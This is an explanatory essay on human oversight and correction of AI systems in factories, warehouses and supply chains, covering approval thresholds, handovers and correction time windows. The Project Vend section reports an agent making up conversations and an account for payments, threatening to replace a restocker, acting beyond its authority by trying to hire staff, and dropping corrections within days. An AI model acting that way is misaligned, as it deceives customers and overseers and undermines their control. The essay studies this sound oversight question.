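# How far people can correct an AI system that manages production and logistics

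## What the machine manages and where people can step in

AI systems now recommend or make many of the decisions that run factories, warehouses and supply chains, such as how hot to run a tank, which product goes on which line, how much stock a shop should order and which lorry carries it. Some only advise, while others have delegated authority, meaning they can act without a person approving each decision. Correction is any human act that stops, changes or reverses what the system does, from crossing out one order to giving the whole job back to people. How much correction is possible depends a good deal on where in the business the system operates and how quickly things happen there.

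### The levels of command

An imaginary dairy makes forty kinds of yoghurt and supplies a chain of 200 shops. The lowest tier of its control system consists of the thermometers in the tanks and the valves on the steam pipes. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), calls these field devices. The next tier is regulatory control, the fast automatic loops that keep flows, levels, pressures and temperatures at their target values, or setpoints. If the setpoint for a fermentation tank is 42 °C and the milk cools slightly, the loop opens the steam valve a little without human involvement.

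The supervisory layer chooses the 42, along with the other setpoints and the operating modes for the loops beneath it. Factory scheduling determines which flavour runs on which filling line and when the line stops for cleaning. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for factory data exchange, places warehouse software at about the same level as scheduling in its guide *Why ISA-95?*. At the top, company-wide planning determines how much milk to buy, how much stock to hold and what to ship to each shop.

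Each level of control works on a different timescale. The control engineer Skogestad (2017), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, gives seconds for regulatory control, minutes for supervisory control, an hour for optimising one part of a plant, a day for optimising the whole site and weeks for scheduling. The ISA-95 standard, which manufacturers use to connect business software with control systems, divides the levels slightly differently but follows the same pattern. According to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, the business level works over days to months, and "real-time" data means data a few seconds old on the factory floor but up to a day old in the planning office.

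Setpoints tie the lower levels together. As Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, explains, each layer hands the one beneath it a target and leaves it to get there. The handover works only if the upper layer is a good deal slower, by a factor of at least four and preferably ten. A simple loop with time constant $\tau$ closes this fraction of the gap to a new setpoint in time $t$:

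$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

A first-order control loop completes 98.2% of its response to a new setpoint within four time constants. If the layer above it, which adjusts the setpoint, is no more than three times slower than the loop, their corrections start to conflict and the process oscillates. The same should apply when the upper layer is a person. An operator who lowers a tank's setpoint, sees no change and lowers it again before the loop has settled is probably making things worse.

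People have always made many of the decisions in this hierarchy. In Skogestad's 2017 scheme, managers handle planning, process engineers work below them, operators share supervisory control with software, and automatic controllers alone run the regulatory level. Skogestad notes that people often still make the decisions above that level by hand, and that most plants have no automatic optimisation layer. Much of the AI now being introduced therefore takes over work that people were doing manually.

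### Which kind of AI sits where

Four kinds of AI system matter here. A forecasting model predicts a quantity, usually demand. An optimiser searches for the plan or setpoints that minimise a stated cost within stated limits. A learned controller chooses control moves using a rule learned from data instead of one derived from an engineer's equations. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal.

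Forecasting and optimisation have long been used in production and logistics. By the end of the 1980s, refineries commonly used model predictive control, in which an optimiser keeps recomputing the next moves from a model of the plant. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in stock control as a formula that recommends an order and an expert who makes the final decision. Learned controllers are mostly intended for the middle of the control hierarchy. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes them supplying setpoints in place of an optimiser or replacing the predictive controller.

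Researchers have tried language-model agents at nearly every level of production control. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz in which agents read sensors and adjusted actuators in a temperature-control task, and another by Xia and colleagues in which a model oversaw a whole production line and issued scheduling and control actions. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes "manager" agents for scheduling and "operator" agents one level down, and leaves repetitive work to conventional controllers.

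Engineers can set precise limits on what an AI supervisor may do. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), language models worked at the supervisory layer of a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have long used as a test case. A model could change nine setpoints within bounds, switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four audited procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move the valves directly. The regulatory loops recalculated the valve positions every 36 seconds, while the model's decisions came at least fifteen minutes apart, so the loops acted at least 25 times between decisions. The study did not compare the models with human operators.

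| Level | At the dairy | Time scale | AI in use or on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Thermometers, steam valves | Continuous | None |
| Regulatory control | Holding a tank at 42 °C | Under a second to seconds | Rarely any; a few experiments with agents |
| Supervisory layer | Choosing the 42 °C | Minutes to hours | Optimisers, learned controllers; agents in simulation |
| Factory scheduling | Flavours, lines, cleaning, warehouse moves | Minutes to weeks | Optimisers; agents in prototypes |
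| Company-wide planning | Milk purchases, shop orders, lorries | Days to months | Forecasting models, optimisers; agents in experiments |

The levels describe activities, and ISA's *Beyond the pyramid* states explicitly that they divide the work by time horizon, regardless of which system does it. One agent with a login to both the ordering software and the tank settings would work at two levels at once.

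### Five depths of correction

Suppose one system at the dairy orders stock for the shops and another chooses the tank temperatures. People can correct either system at five depths. A correction's depth is how much of the system's later behaviour it affects, not how hard it is to make.

The shallowest correction is an override, in which a person replaces one of the system's decisions with their own. For example, if the system orders 600 pots of strawberry for a shop that is closed for repairs that week, a planner can change the order to zero. The system may well order another 600 the next day if it has no record of the repairs.

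Changing a limit or a setpoint has a wider effect, because it applies to every later decision until someone changes it back. For example, the planner can cap any shop's order at 300 pots, or an operator can lower the tank from 42 °C to 40 °C. The cap is a fixed limit, meaning that something outside the ordering system enforces it. A new target can be less dependable than a cap if a language model has to help carry it out. In one of Alhazmi's test cases, the model had to switch on an extra control loop for the plant to reach a new product grade target. In all three runs the model did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added a line to the model's status summary showing the gap between the target and the actual grade. With that line added, the model switched on the loop every time, and the error fell to 0.2 points.

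People can also stop the system without stopping the dairy. If they turn off the temperature software, the regulatory loops keep holding the last setpoints they received and the milk ferments as before. If they turn off the ordering system, lorries already on the road still arrive, but the shops get nothing after that until someone else orders. Shutting down the plant is a separate action. Interlocks, the fixed logic that shuts equipment down when it crosses a hard limit, can also do this without anyone's approval.

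Changing the goal alters what the system is trying to achieve, and in an ordering formula the goal can come down to two numbers. Baek and colleagues use the standard ratio

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p+h}$$

where $p$ is the profit on a unit sold and $h$ is the cost of holding an unsold unit for one period. The nearer $\rho$ is to 1, the more the rule leans towards overstocking. If a pot earns 40 cents and costs 10 cents to hold, $\rho$ is 0.8, and the rule aims, roughly, to have enough stock four times in five. Suppose the dairy tires of throwing yoghurt away and enters a holding cost of 40 cents. The ratio drops to 0.5 and the stock target falls in every shop.

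A language-model agent's goal is mostly written as text. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins* counts it as an advantage that staff who cannot program can change an agent's behaviour by editing its instructions. But text seems to control behaviour less reliably than a formula does, so editing the goal may be the easiest correction to make and the least certain to work. Baek and colleagues found that language models on their own responded less accurately than the formula to the balance between too much stock and too little. Alhazmi instructed models to leave alone any disturbance that would settle by itself, but they intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right move was to do nothing. Although only one of those 40 interventions led to an emergency shutdown, Alhazmi concludes that restraint needs an enforced gate in front of the model, because the written instruction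 did not secure it.

Withdrawing the system's authority is the most far-reaching intervention. The dairy no longer lets the software place orders; the software may still suggest them, but a planner decides. Unlike a stop, which can end after ten minutes with the same system placing orders again, withdrawal gives the job to a person. It also requires the dairy to still employ people who know how to do it.

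### Three arrangements between people and the system

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a research seminar (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), uses the common label "human in the loop" for this. The time needed for approvals adds up quickly. Forty products in 200 shops make 8,000 order lines a day, and at ten seconds each, a planner would need 22 hours to approve them.

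Approving moves one at a time can also miss problems that build up across several moves. In Alhazmi's simulations, a program tested each proposed move by simulating the plant six hours ahead before approving it. Three of the 156 runs under a model's supervision ended in an emergency shutdown, even though every move carried out in those runs had passed the test. The moves were acceptable individually, but their combined effect upset the level in one vessel over 10 to 22 hours. A person who judged each proposal separately could make the same mistake.

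In the next arrangement, called "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. That person may check every output or only samples. Delegation begins here, because an order goes out unless the planner stops it, even if the planner is away.

In the loosest of the three, a person gives guidance at intervals and the system makes the decisions in between. Baek and colleagues compared this with giving people the final say, using a classroom ordering game with 69 participants. When participants saw a language model's recommendation and made the final decision themselves, they scored 0.534 on a normalised profit scale. When the model placed the orders and participants could send it strategic advice every four periods, the score was 0.464. The model alone scored 0.482. In this game, people improved on the model's score when they had the final say, but not when they gave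 periodic advice. However, the players had only one product to think about at a time, and the planner with 8,000 order lines cannot make every final decision.

### Oversight and control

All three arrangements put a person near the system, but that person may not be able to change anything, and the usual terms blur this distinction. Langer and colleagues define oversight to include intervening. Baek and colleagues use "control" for the final say over each order and "oversight" for the periodic advice. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two largely by timing: control is operational and comes before or during the action, while oversight belongs to governance or comes afterwards. For the dairy, "oversight" here means watching and judging, and "control" means being able to change the outcome.

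People may be able to see what the system is doing without being able to change it, or the reverse. A night supervisor with a read-only login can see a ruinous order forming but can't stop it. An operator with a stop button and no display can halt the system but can't see what it is doing. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm always requires control, since spotting a fault prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. They give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which a company can describe either as one system that includes a person or as a machine followed by a separate check. At the dairy, an inspector who can only reject pots controls what leaves the building but not what the line does next, whichever description the managers prefer.

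The formal power to override a system may not achieve much either. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that people with this power may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Salgado-Criado, in *Human oversight of artificial intelligence*, treats oversight as recursive, repeating inside an organisation's own control loops. The planner oversees the ordering system and a manager oversees the planner, and at each level it matters what the overseer could change.

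The speed of a process limits how far people can correct it. Manheim and Homewood cite fuel injection in a car as a process too quick for anyone to supervise live, so engineers control it by fixing its limits beforehand. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned as early as 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to step in. Nobody can override the individual movements of the dairy's steam valve, for example, but an operator can change its target temperature at any hour. With the milk purchase, by contrast, a planner may have hours to cancel the order, but once the tanker has unloaded, no change of settings can return the milk. How far people can correct the machine must therefore be assessed separately at each level, by asking which of the five corrections are still possible there and for how long.

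## How control is handed over, and how little it takes

Handing control to an AI system can be a small job, because many plants and planning systems already receive their instructions through software. The control loop on the dairy's fermentation tank accepts a setpoint of 42 °C in the same form whether an operator types it or a program sends it. A supplier gets the same purchase order whether it was issued by a planner or generated by an automatic rule. When an AI system already produces the numbers and a person only copies them across, someone can hand over control by giving the system's account permission to write values as well as read them.

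### Raising the approval threshold

A business can also hand over authority in steps. It sets an approval threshold, an order value below which the software releases orders by itself, and raises it as managers grow more confident. Suppose the dairy's 8,000 daily order lines are worth €40 on average, with many small ones and a few large ones. If their values follow an exponential distribution, a simple model for that kind of spread, the share of lines above a threshold of $T$ euros is

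$$e^{-T/40}$$

Doubling the threshold squares this share, so the number of orders a person sees falls quickly.

| Threshold | Lines a planner sees each day | Share of lines | Share of order value | Time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 22 hours |
| €20 | 4,852 | 61% | 91% | 13.5 hours |
| €40 | 2,943 | 37% | 74% | 8.2 hours |
| €80 | 1,083 | 14% | 41% | 3 hours |
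| €120 | 398 | 5% | 20% | 1.1 hours |
| €200 | 54 | 0.7% | 4% | 9 minutes |

Moving down a row means editing one number, the threshold. The first two increases are hard to avoid, since one planner can't get through the list in a working day until the threshold reaches about €40. The later ones are optional, and the money column makes them look safer than they are. At €80 the planner sees only one line in seven, but those lines make up 41% of the spending. Small errors below the threshold can still add up. A fault that adds €30 to one order line in each of the 200 shops costs €6,000 a day, and with a threshold of €120 about nine in ten of those lines would go out unchecked.

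A company can also use the consequences of a mistake, rather than order value, to decide when the software may act alone. HFS Research recommends this in *The supply chain AI debate is over*, which it produced with the services company Genpact. HFS would let the software act if a wrong decision adds $50 a kilo to an air shipment, because waiting seven hours for someone to log in and approve a new route costs more than the error. It would keep a person in charge if a mistake could harm a patient.

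### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the manual work took too much effort and asked whether they could have the energy savings without it. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

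Every five minutes the software took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action that broke a safety limit or whose effect it could not confidently predict, then sent the best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the older rule-based controller would take over.

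Gamble and Gao kept the system within a narrow operating range at first and planned to widen it later, much as a planner might raise an order threshold. They report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than past performance at launch and about 30% better nine months later. These are Google's own figures for its own buildings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still quotes Google's 2016 figure of up to 40%, and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators would achieve.

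DeepMind then tried a similar method outside Google in live tests at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% over the existing controllers, which engineers had already tuned for the trial. Each building's management system had to be modified so that it could switch between following its own rules and accepting setpoints from outside.

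Writing down what the AI must not do proved harder. The learned controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The building managers could recognise a bad situation, but had never needed to state all their rules precisely. In some cases the rules they supplied left no permitted action, and the engineers and managers had to work out together which rules were really needed.

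Direct control has spread slowly since then. Jim Gao, who led the Google work, co-founded a company called Phaidra in 2019 to sell it to others. According to TBPN Digest's *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents* (2025), Phaidra's software sends commands to local control systems, which carry them out automatically. Phaidra advertises autonomous control of cooling at the drug company Merck's largest manufacturing site, though this is the supplier's own claim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two buildings as coming from field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

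Most data-centre operators remain wary of giving AI control. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 31% of about 600 respondents said they would let a properly trained AI system control equipment, for example by choosing cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let one change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%.

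### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a learned controller move valves directly at a plant in Yokkaichi. The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation had never controlled two valves on one distillation column well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand to keep the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat.

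Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a handover in three steps. The controller first learned on a simulator. Operators then typed the valve settings it proposed into the plant's control system, which let engineers use the staff's knowledge to refine the controller. In the last step the controller entered the settings itself. This was the main change from the second step, which needed the same calculations and used the same valves.

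The controller ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022. It started again with an improved model after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and that no problems arose during the year-long test. The later account describes the controller as part of routine operations. Both accounts come from the supplier and its customer, so they are better evidence that this handover lasted than that a handover elsewhere would go as smoothly.

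### Supply-chain agents on sale and in use

Large software suppliers now offer language-model agents for planning and logistics. A senior manager at Blue Yonder, which sells supply-chain software, says that its warehouse, logistics and inventory agents have moved from monitoring to more autonomous actions (Hof, 2026, *Supply chain operations turns agentic*). The consultancy Deloitte points out that agents now come built into planning software that companies already own, and that supply-chain staff without data-science training can get one working in days.

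Deloitte reports that the more than 30 agents at the freight company C.H. Robinson processed over three million shipment tasks in 2025. That is large-scale use, but the count doesn't show how many tasks were decisions that a person would otherwise have approved. In a study that Deloitte cites elsewhere, more than half of supply-chain executives said they were deploying agents to automate workflows. That figure has the same limitation, because deployed agents can include both those that look up delivery dates and those that order lorries.

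The numbers are much lower in surveys about AI's authority to act. In RELEX Solutions' *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 500 leaders in retail, wholesale and manufacturing, only 10% trusted AI with critical decisions without human review, while 54% preferred AI to suggest and people to decide. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited their agents to looking up information.

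HFS Research found that 83% of organisations were investing in supply-chain AI but only 13% had finished deploying it in even one area. When HFS and Genpact then met more than 30 senior managers in New York and London, almost none could name a part of their supply chain that sensed, decided and acted without a person. RELEX sells planning software and Genpact sells related services, so both may gain from telling customers they are falling behind. But *Advancing the Mind, Body and Soul of Sentient Operations*, by the Gartner adviser McDaniel (2026), reports much the same from two industry conferences, where executives said that "very little" of their work was autonomous.

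HFS found that managers still insisted on approving routine decisions one by one, so companies installed systems that could act on their own but used them only to make recommendations. The low figures therefore don't show that the software is unable to act. A manager could quickly drop the approval requirement, and the company could profit from it. One carmaker told HFS that spotting a cluster of seat-heating faults and rearranging production and stock in response used to take 21 days, and that agents had cut this to three hours.

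The approvals can also help train the system to act without them. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes people checking an agent's proposals at first, while the system records their decisions and learns from them. The agent is given more autonomy as it becomes more accurate. Metzger works for the software company SAP, so this is a supplier's view of how delegation should go, but it shows that some suppliers see the approval stage as temporary.

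### Project Vend, a shop run by an agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) records in unusual detail what happens after a handover. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the AI safety company Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and played the wholesaler.

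In *Project Vend*, the programmer Willison reproduces some of Claudius's instructions. Claudius had to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The inventory had room for about 30 of each product. The instructions included a request not to place orders "excessively larger than this", but no fixed limit.

The first phase, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius bought metal cubes after a customer asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, gave some goods away and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

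Staff tried to correct Claudius by talking to it, but the corrections did not reliably last. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered, so it is hard to credit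 the staff with fixing it.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and take payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before replying to new requests. Its prices rose and the waits it promised grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic ranks the procedures among its most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

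A second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Yet Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop was still giving up revenue in other ways. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and, as Anthropic points out, shared many of its weaknesses, so a supervisor of this kind is a poor substitute for an independent check.

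People still had to step in. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to explain that it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Cash.

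Claudius had no access to a payment interface in this phase, so a person had to approve every purchase. It could set prices, give discounts and make promises to customers without approval, and all three incidents began with actions of this kind. The customers enjoyed tricking the agent, which an ordinary shop's customers would probably do less often, and more recent models may be harder to fool. But a company that requires approval only for payments could have similar problems, because an agent can make large commitments on its behalf without spending anything.

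### What slows the handover

Permission that is easy to grant can be useless if the AI system has bad or incomplete data. Supply-chain executives told McDaniel that the same data field could hold different values in different business units, and that staff often hadn't filled it in correctly. At one pet-food and confectionery company in the HFS study, an AI system could spot, 15 days ahead, an order that the company would be unable to fill. But it could not safely change the production plan, because the plan reflected promises to important customers that only the planners knew about.

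Disconnected systems are another obstacle. The managers who spoke to HFS described work spread across business software, spreadsheets and partners' systems, and some needed about six weeks to respond to a new tariff. In factories and data centres, the makers of control equipment may restrict outside access to it. TBPN Digest reports that much of Phaidra's work is building connections to such equipment. A company without these connections has to build them before it can give an AI system any permissions.

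If a mistake could damage equipment or hurt someone, safety approval adds further stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing liquid-cooling controllers, proposes a cautious route for data centres. After simulation and tests with real hardware, the AI runs in "shadow mode", logging its decisions without carrying them out. Operators compare the log with what the existing controller did. The AI then takes supervised control of a non-critical part of the site before anyone gives it more. Each stage takes time, and a failure at any of them can send the project back to an earlier one.

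Physical work also stays with people. Phaidra's software can change how hard a chiller runs, but a person still has to take the chiller offline and clean it, just as people had to stack the shelves for Claudius.

Companies can also grow more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The survey covered software deployment, not factory production, and two monthly readings are too few to establish a trend. Even so, growing familiarity with agents does not seem to lead automatically to more delegation.

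### Taking control back

In software, taking control back can be as easy as giving it. During their three-month trials, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the old controller. Control switched at once, but the building took longer to respond. They left the first two hours after each handover out of their analysis because one controller's effects could carry over into the other's turn.

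Some systems can also give up control by themselves. The learned controller in those buildings handed over to the old rules when it had no safe action left. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes language-model agents designed to hand over to a cautious backup controller or a human operator if they fail to find an acceptable move within a set number of attempts.

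Going back to the old arrangement would require more of people at Yokkaichi. Staff there say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves that used to mean experienced operators making adjustments by hand. ENEOS Materials lists the retirement of such operators among the industry's problems. It was also unclear who should stop the AI. During the 35-day run, operators unnerved by unfamiliar valve movements telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether it was all right to stop it.

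The dairy would have a similar difficulty with its orders. Suppose it has raised the approval threshold to €120 and then, after a bad week, lowers it to €40. The edit takes a few seconds, but the planner's daily list grows from 398 lines to 2,943. The dairy may have given that planner other work in the meantime, and people who rely on a system for long enough can also lose practice at the job. The approval screen might also have been removed. Wilson (2026) reports in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* that Blue Yonder's chief design officer wants to remove steps that the system no longer needs a person to confirm. To take back control of its orders, the dairy would need somewhere to approve them and seven more hours of a planner's time every day.

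## The time left for a correction

Taking control back does no good if it happens too late. The dairy's planner can lower the approval threshold at any moment, but the new threshold can't recall fruit that a supplier has already shipped. For a correction to work, people have to finish it, and the process has to respond, before the harm becomes permanent:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

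The time available for a correction runs from the moment the error begins until nobody can undo the harm. In that time, people have to notice the error, find its cause, choose a remedy and carry it out, and then the process has to react. Training and better displays can shorten the human part, but they can't make a tank of milk cool faster once the operator has turned the heat down.

Response time should probably be measured until the operator has made the correction, because acknowledging alarms takes time without correcting the fault. *OperAItor* (2026), which presents AI agents for running chemical plants through faults, points out that acknowledging an alarm neither changes the state of the process nor releases an interlock. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of plant operators in a simulator, the response time for one fault ran until the operator had set a nitrogen valve to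 the correct value, and the researchers counted acknowledged alarms separately.

### Time to limit

Nobody knows $t_{\text{harm}}$ exactly while a fault is developing. A control room can estimate it by dividing the remaining margin $m$ by the rate $s$ at which the process is using that margin up:

$$t_{\text{limit}} = \frac{m}{s}$$

Alhazmi gave the language models in his simulated plant the time to limit for every variable with a shutdown limit, listing the most urgent first. The reactor normally ran at 2,705 kPa and the interlock stopped the plant at 3,000 kPa, a margin of 295 kPa. If the pressure is rising by 75 kPa an hour, the time to limit is 295 ÷ 75, or about 3.9 hours. When Alhazmi disturbed the feed and left only the basic control loops running, the plant shut down about four hours later. Strictly, 3.9 hours is how long people have to act before the interlock automatically shuts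 down the plant, which halts production but protects the reactor.

The estimate assumes that the pressure will keep rising at a constant rate. Some reactions give off heat that speeds them up, so they give off heat even faster. If the rate starts at 75 kPa an hour but doubles every hour, the reactor reaches its limit in 1.9 hours instead of 3.9.

Measuring the rate also takes time. Alhazmi's software fitted a line through the past hour of readings, which filters out noise but makes the estimate slow to reflect a change. When pressure has been rising steadily at 75 kPa an hour for half an hour, half the readings still come from before the rise, and the fitted rate is only 37.5 kPa an hour. The formula then gives 6.9 hours when the true figure is 3.4.

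The control loops can hide the trend altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If a loop holds the pressure steady by opening a vent a little further every few minutes, the pressure has no slope and seems as if it will never reach its limit. The real margin is how much further the vent can open, and the pressure starts to climb only when the vent is fully open.

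Even a correct estimate doesn't guarantee enough time, because people usually don't start work until an alarm sounds. Suppose the engineers set the reactor's alarm at 2,850 kPa. If the pressure rises by 75 kPa an hour, it sets off the alarm after nearly two hours and causes a shutdown two hours later. Suppose also that the operator needs 30 minutes to find the cause, ten to choose a remedy and five to carry it out, and that the reactor takes another 45 minutes to respond. The correction then takes an hour and a half, which leaves half an hour to spare. If the pressure rises twice as fast, the alarm sounds an hour before the shutdown, which is too late. The alarm gives enough warning only when the pressure rises by less than 100 kPa an hour.

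*RISK* (2026) describes a method for finding faults of this kind, which it calls "too-late-to-recover" vulnerabilities. For each stretch of normal operation, the method records the smallest margin left before the safety boundary, the shortest estimated time to reach it, and the fastest rate at which the plant regained margin. In one example, the alarm sounds at a level of 90 and the safety boundary is at 100. Normally the level peaks below the boundary and the recovery action brings it down. But the ten-unit gap is so small that a modest deviation could carry the level past the point where the usual action is enough, even if the alarm and the pump work as designed.

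### From a robot arm to a purchase order

A robot arm moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a steel post 30 centimetres away will hit it in 0.2 seconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so nobody watching the arm can prevent the collision. Only an automatic stop or a speed limit set earlier can prevent it.

Some reactors allow almost as little time. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) concerns reactors that can easily produce heat faster than their cooling can remove it. In its illustrative requirements, the controls must stop sending commands for more initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, at the first update after an overload, and must begin using a lower pressure setpoint within 30 seconds. One controller met the response deadlines with a time setting of 40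 seconds and missed them with 80. An operator who spent a minute reading the screen would also miss the 30-second deadline. Knowing that a process uses a reactor is therefore not enough to decide whether a person has time to step in.

A production schedule gives people longer, though not always when they are at work. Suppose the dairy's scheduling software finishes the next day's plan at 10 pm. The plan puts hazelnut yoghurt on a filling line from 6 am and plain yoghurt on the same line from 10 am, without the cleaning stop between them. Anyone who notices before 10 am can fix this in minutes. That gives people twelve hours, but most of them are at night, when perhaps nobody is reading schedules.

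Purchase orders look easier still. Suppose the dairy's fruit supplier has a lead time of two weeks, meaning that fruit arrives 14 days after the dairy orders it, and accepts cancellations for two days. A faulty forecast makes the software order 500 kg too much every day. The planner watches the stock in the warehouse, where nothing looks wrong until the first delivery arrives on day 14. By then the software has placed 14 inflated orders, and the planner can cancel only the last two. With a daily excess $q$, a lead time of $L$ days and a cancellation period of $c$ days, the surplus that the dairy can no longer refuse is

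$$q\,(L - c) = 500 \times (14 - 2) = 6{,}000 \text{ kg}$$

A supplier that shipped in three days would have left the dairy with 500 kg. The longer lead time slows the process and makes the error harder to correct, because the error stays hidden while commitments accumulate. The supplier may also have bought extra fruit to meet the inflated orders, so the surplus can grow further up the supply chain.

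| Case | Time before the window closes | Time people need | Can a person correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm 30 cm from a post | 0.2 seconds | At least 0.25 seconds to react | No |
| Reactor gaining 75 kPa an hour | 2 hours after the alarm | 1.5 hours | Yes, with half an hour to spare |
| Schedule without a cleaning stop | 12 hours | Minutes, once someone reads it | Yes, if someone checks before 10 am |
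| Fruit order with a two-week lead time | 2 days | 14 days before the stock shows the error | Only the last two of 14 orders |

The times for the dairy and the robot are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. People can be too late to correct a mistake because the robot's arm moves too fast for them or because the evidence about the fruit reaches them too slowly.

### Actions that can and cannot be undone

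An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state with little money or effort. It is hard to reverse if restoring that state, or making up for most of the damage, takes a lot of money or effort. It is irreversible if people cannot restore the earlier state.

The same mistake can pass through all three. Until the plain yoghurt starts down the uncleaned line, the planner can simply add the missing cleaning stop to the schedule. After that, the dairy has to throw away the contaminated pots and make new ones. Once the lorries have left, it has to recall the pots from shops, which costs much more. A recall comes too late for a customer with a nut allergy who has already eaten one. Anyone assessing an action should therefore ask how long it stays reversible and at what points correcting it becomes more expensive.

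Approval thresholds based on money don't reflect how much time is left for a correction. Removing a cleaning stop saves a few euros and would pass under almost any threshold. A €10,000 order for lids would go to a planner for approval, even though the supplier will cancel it free of charge.

Records also matter, because an operator can reverse a change from 42 °C to 40 °C only if they know the old value was 42. That is easy for one tank but harder when a system has adjusted hundreds of settings overnight, each in response to the others, and nobody has saved the earlier set.

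### Wiener and Bainbridge on speed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people may, in principle, come to understand every part of a machine they build. But he worried that if the machine works much faster than its operators think, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

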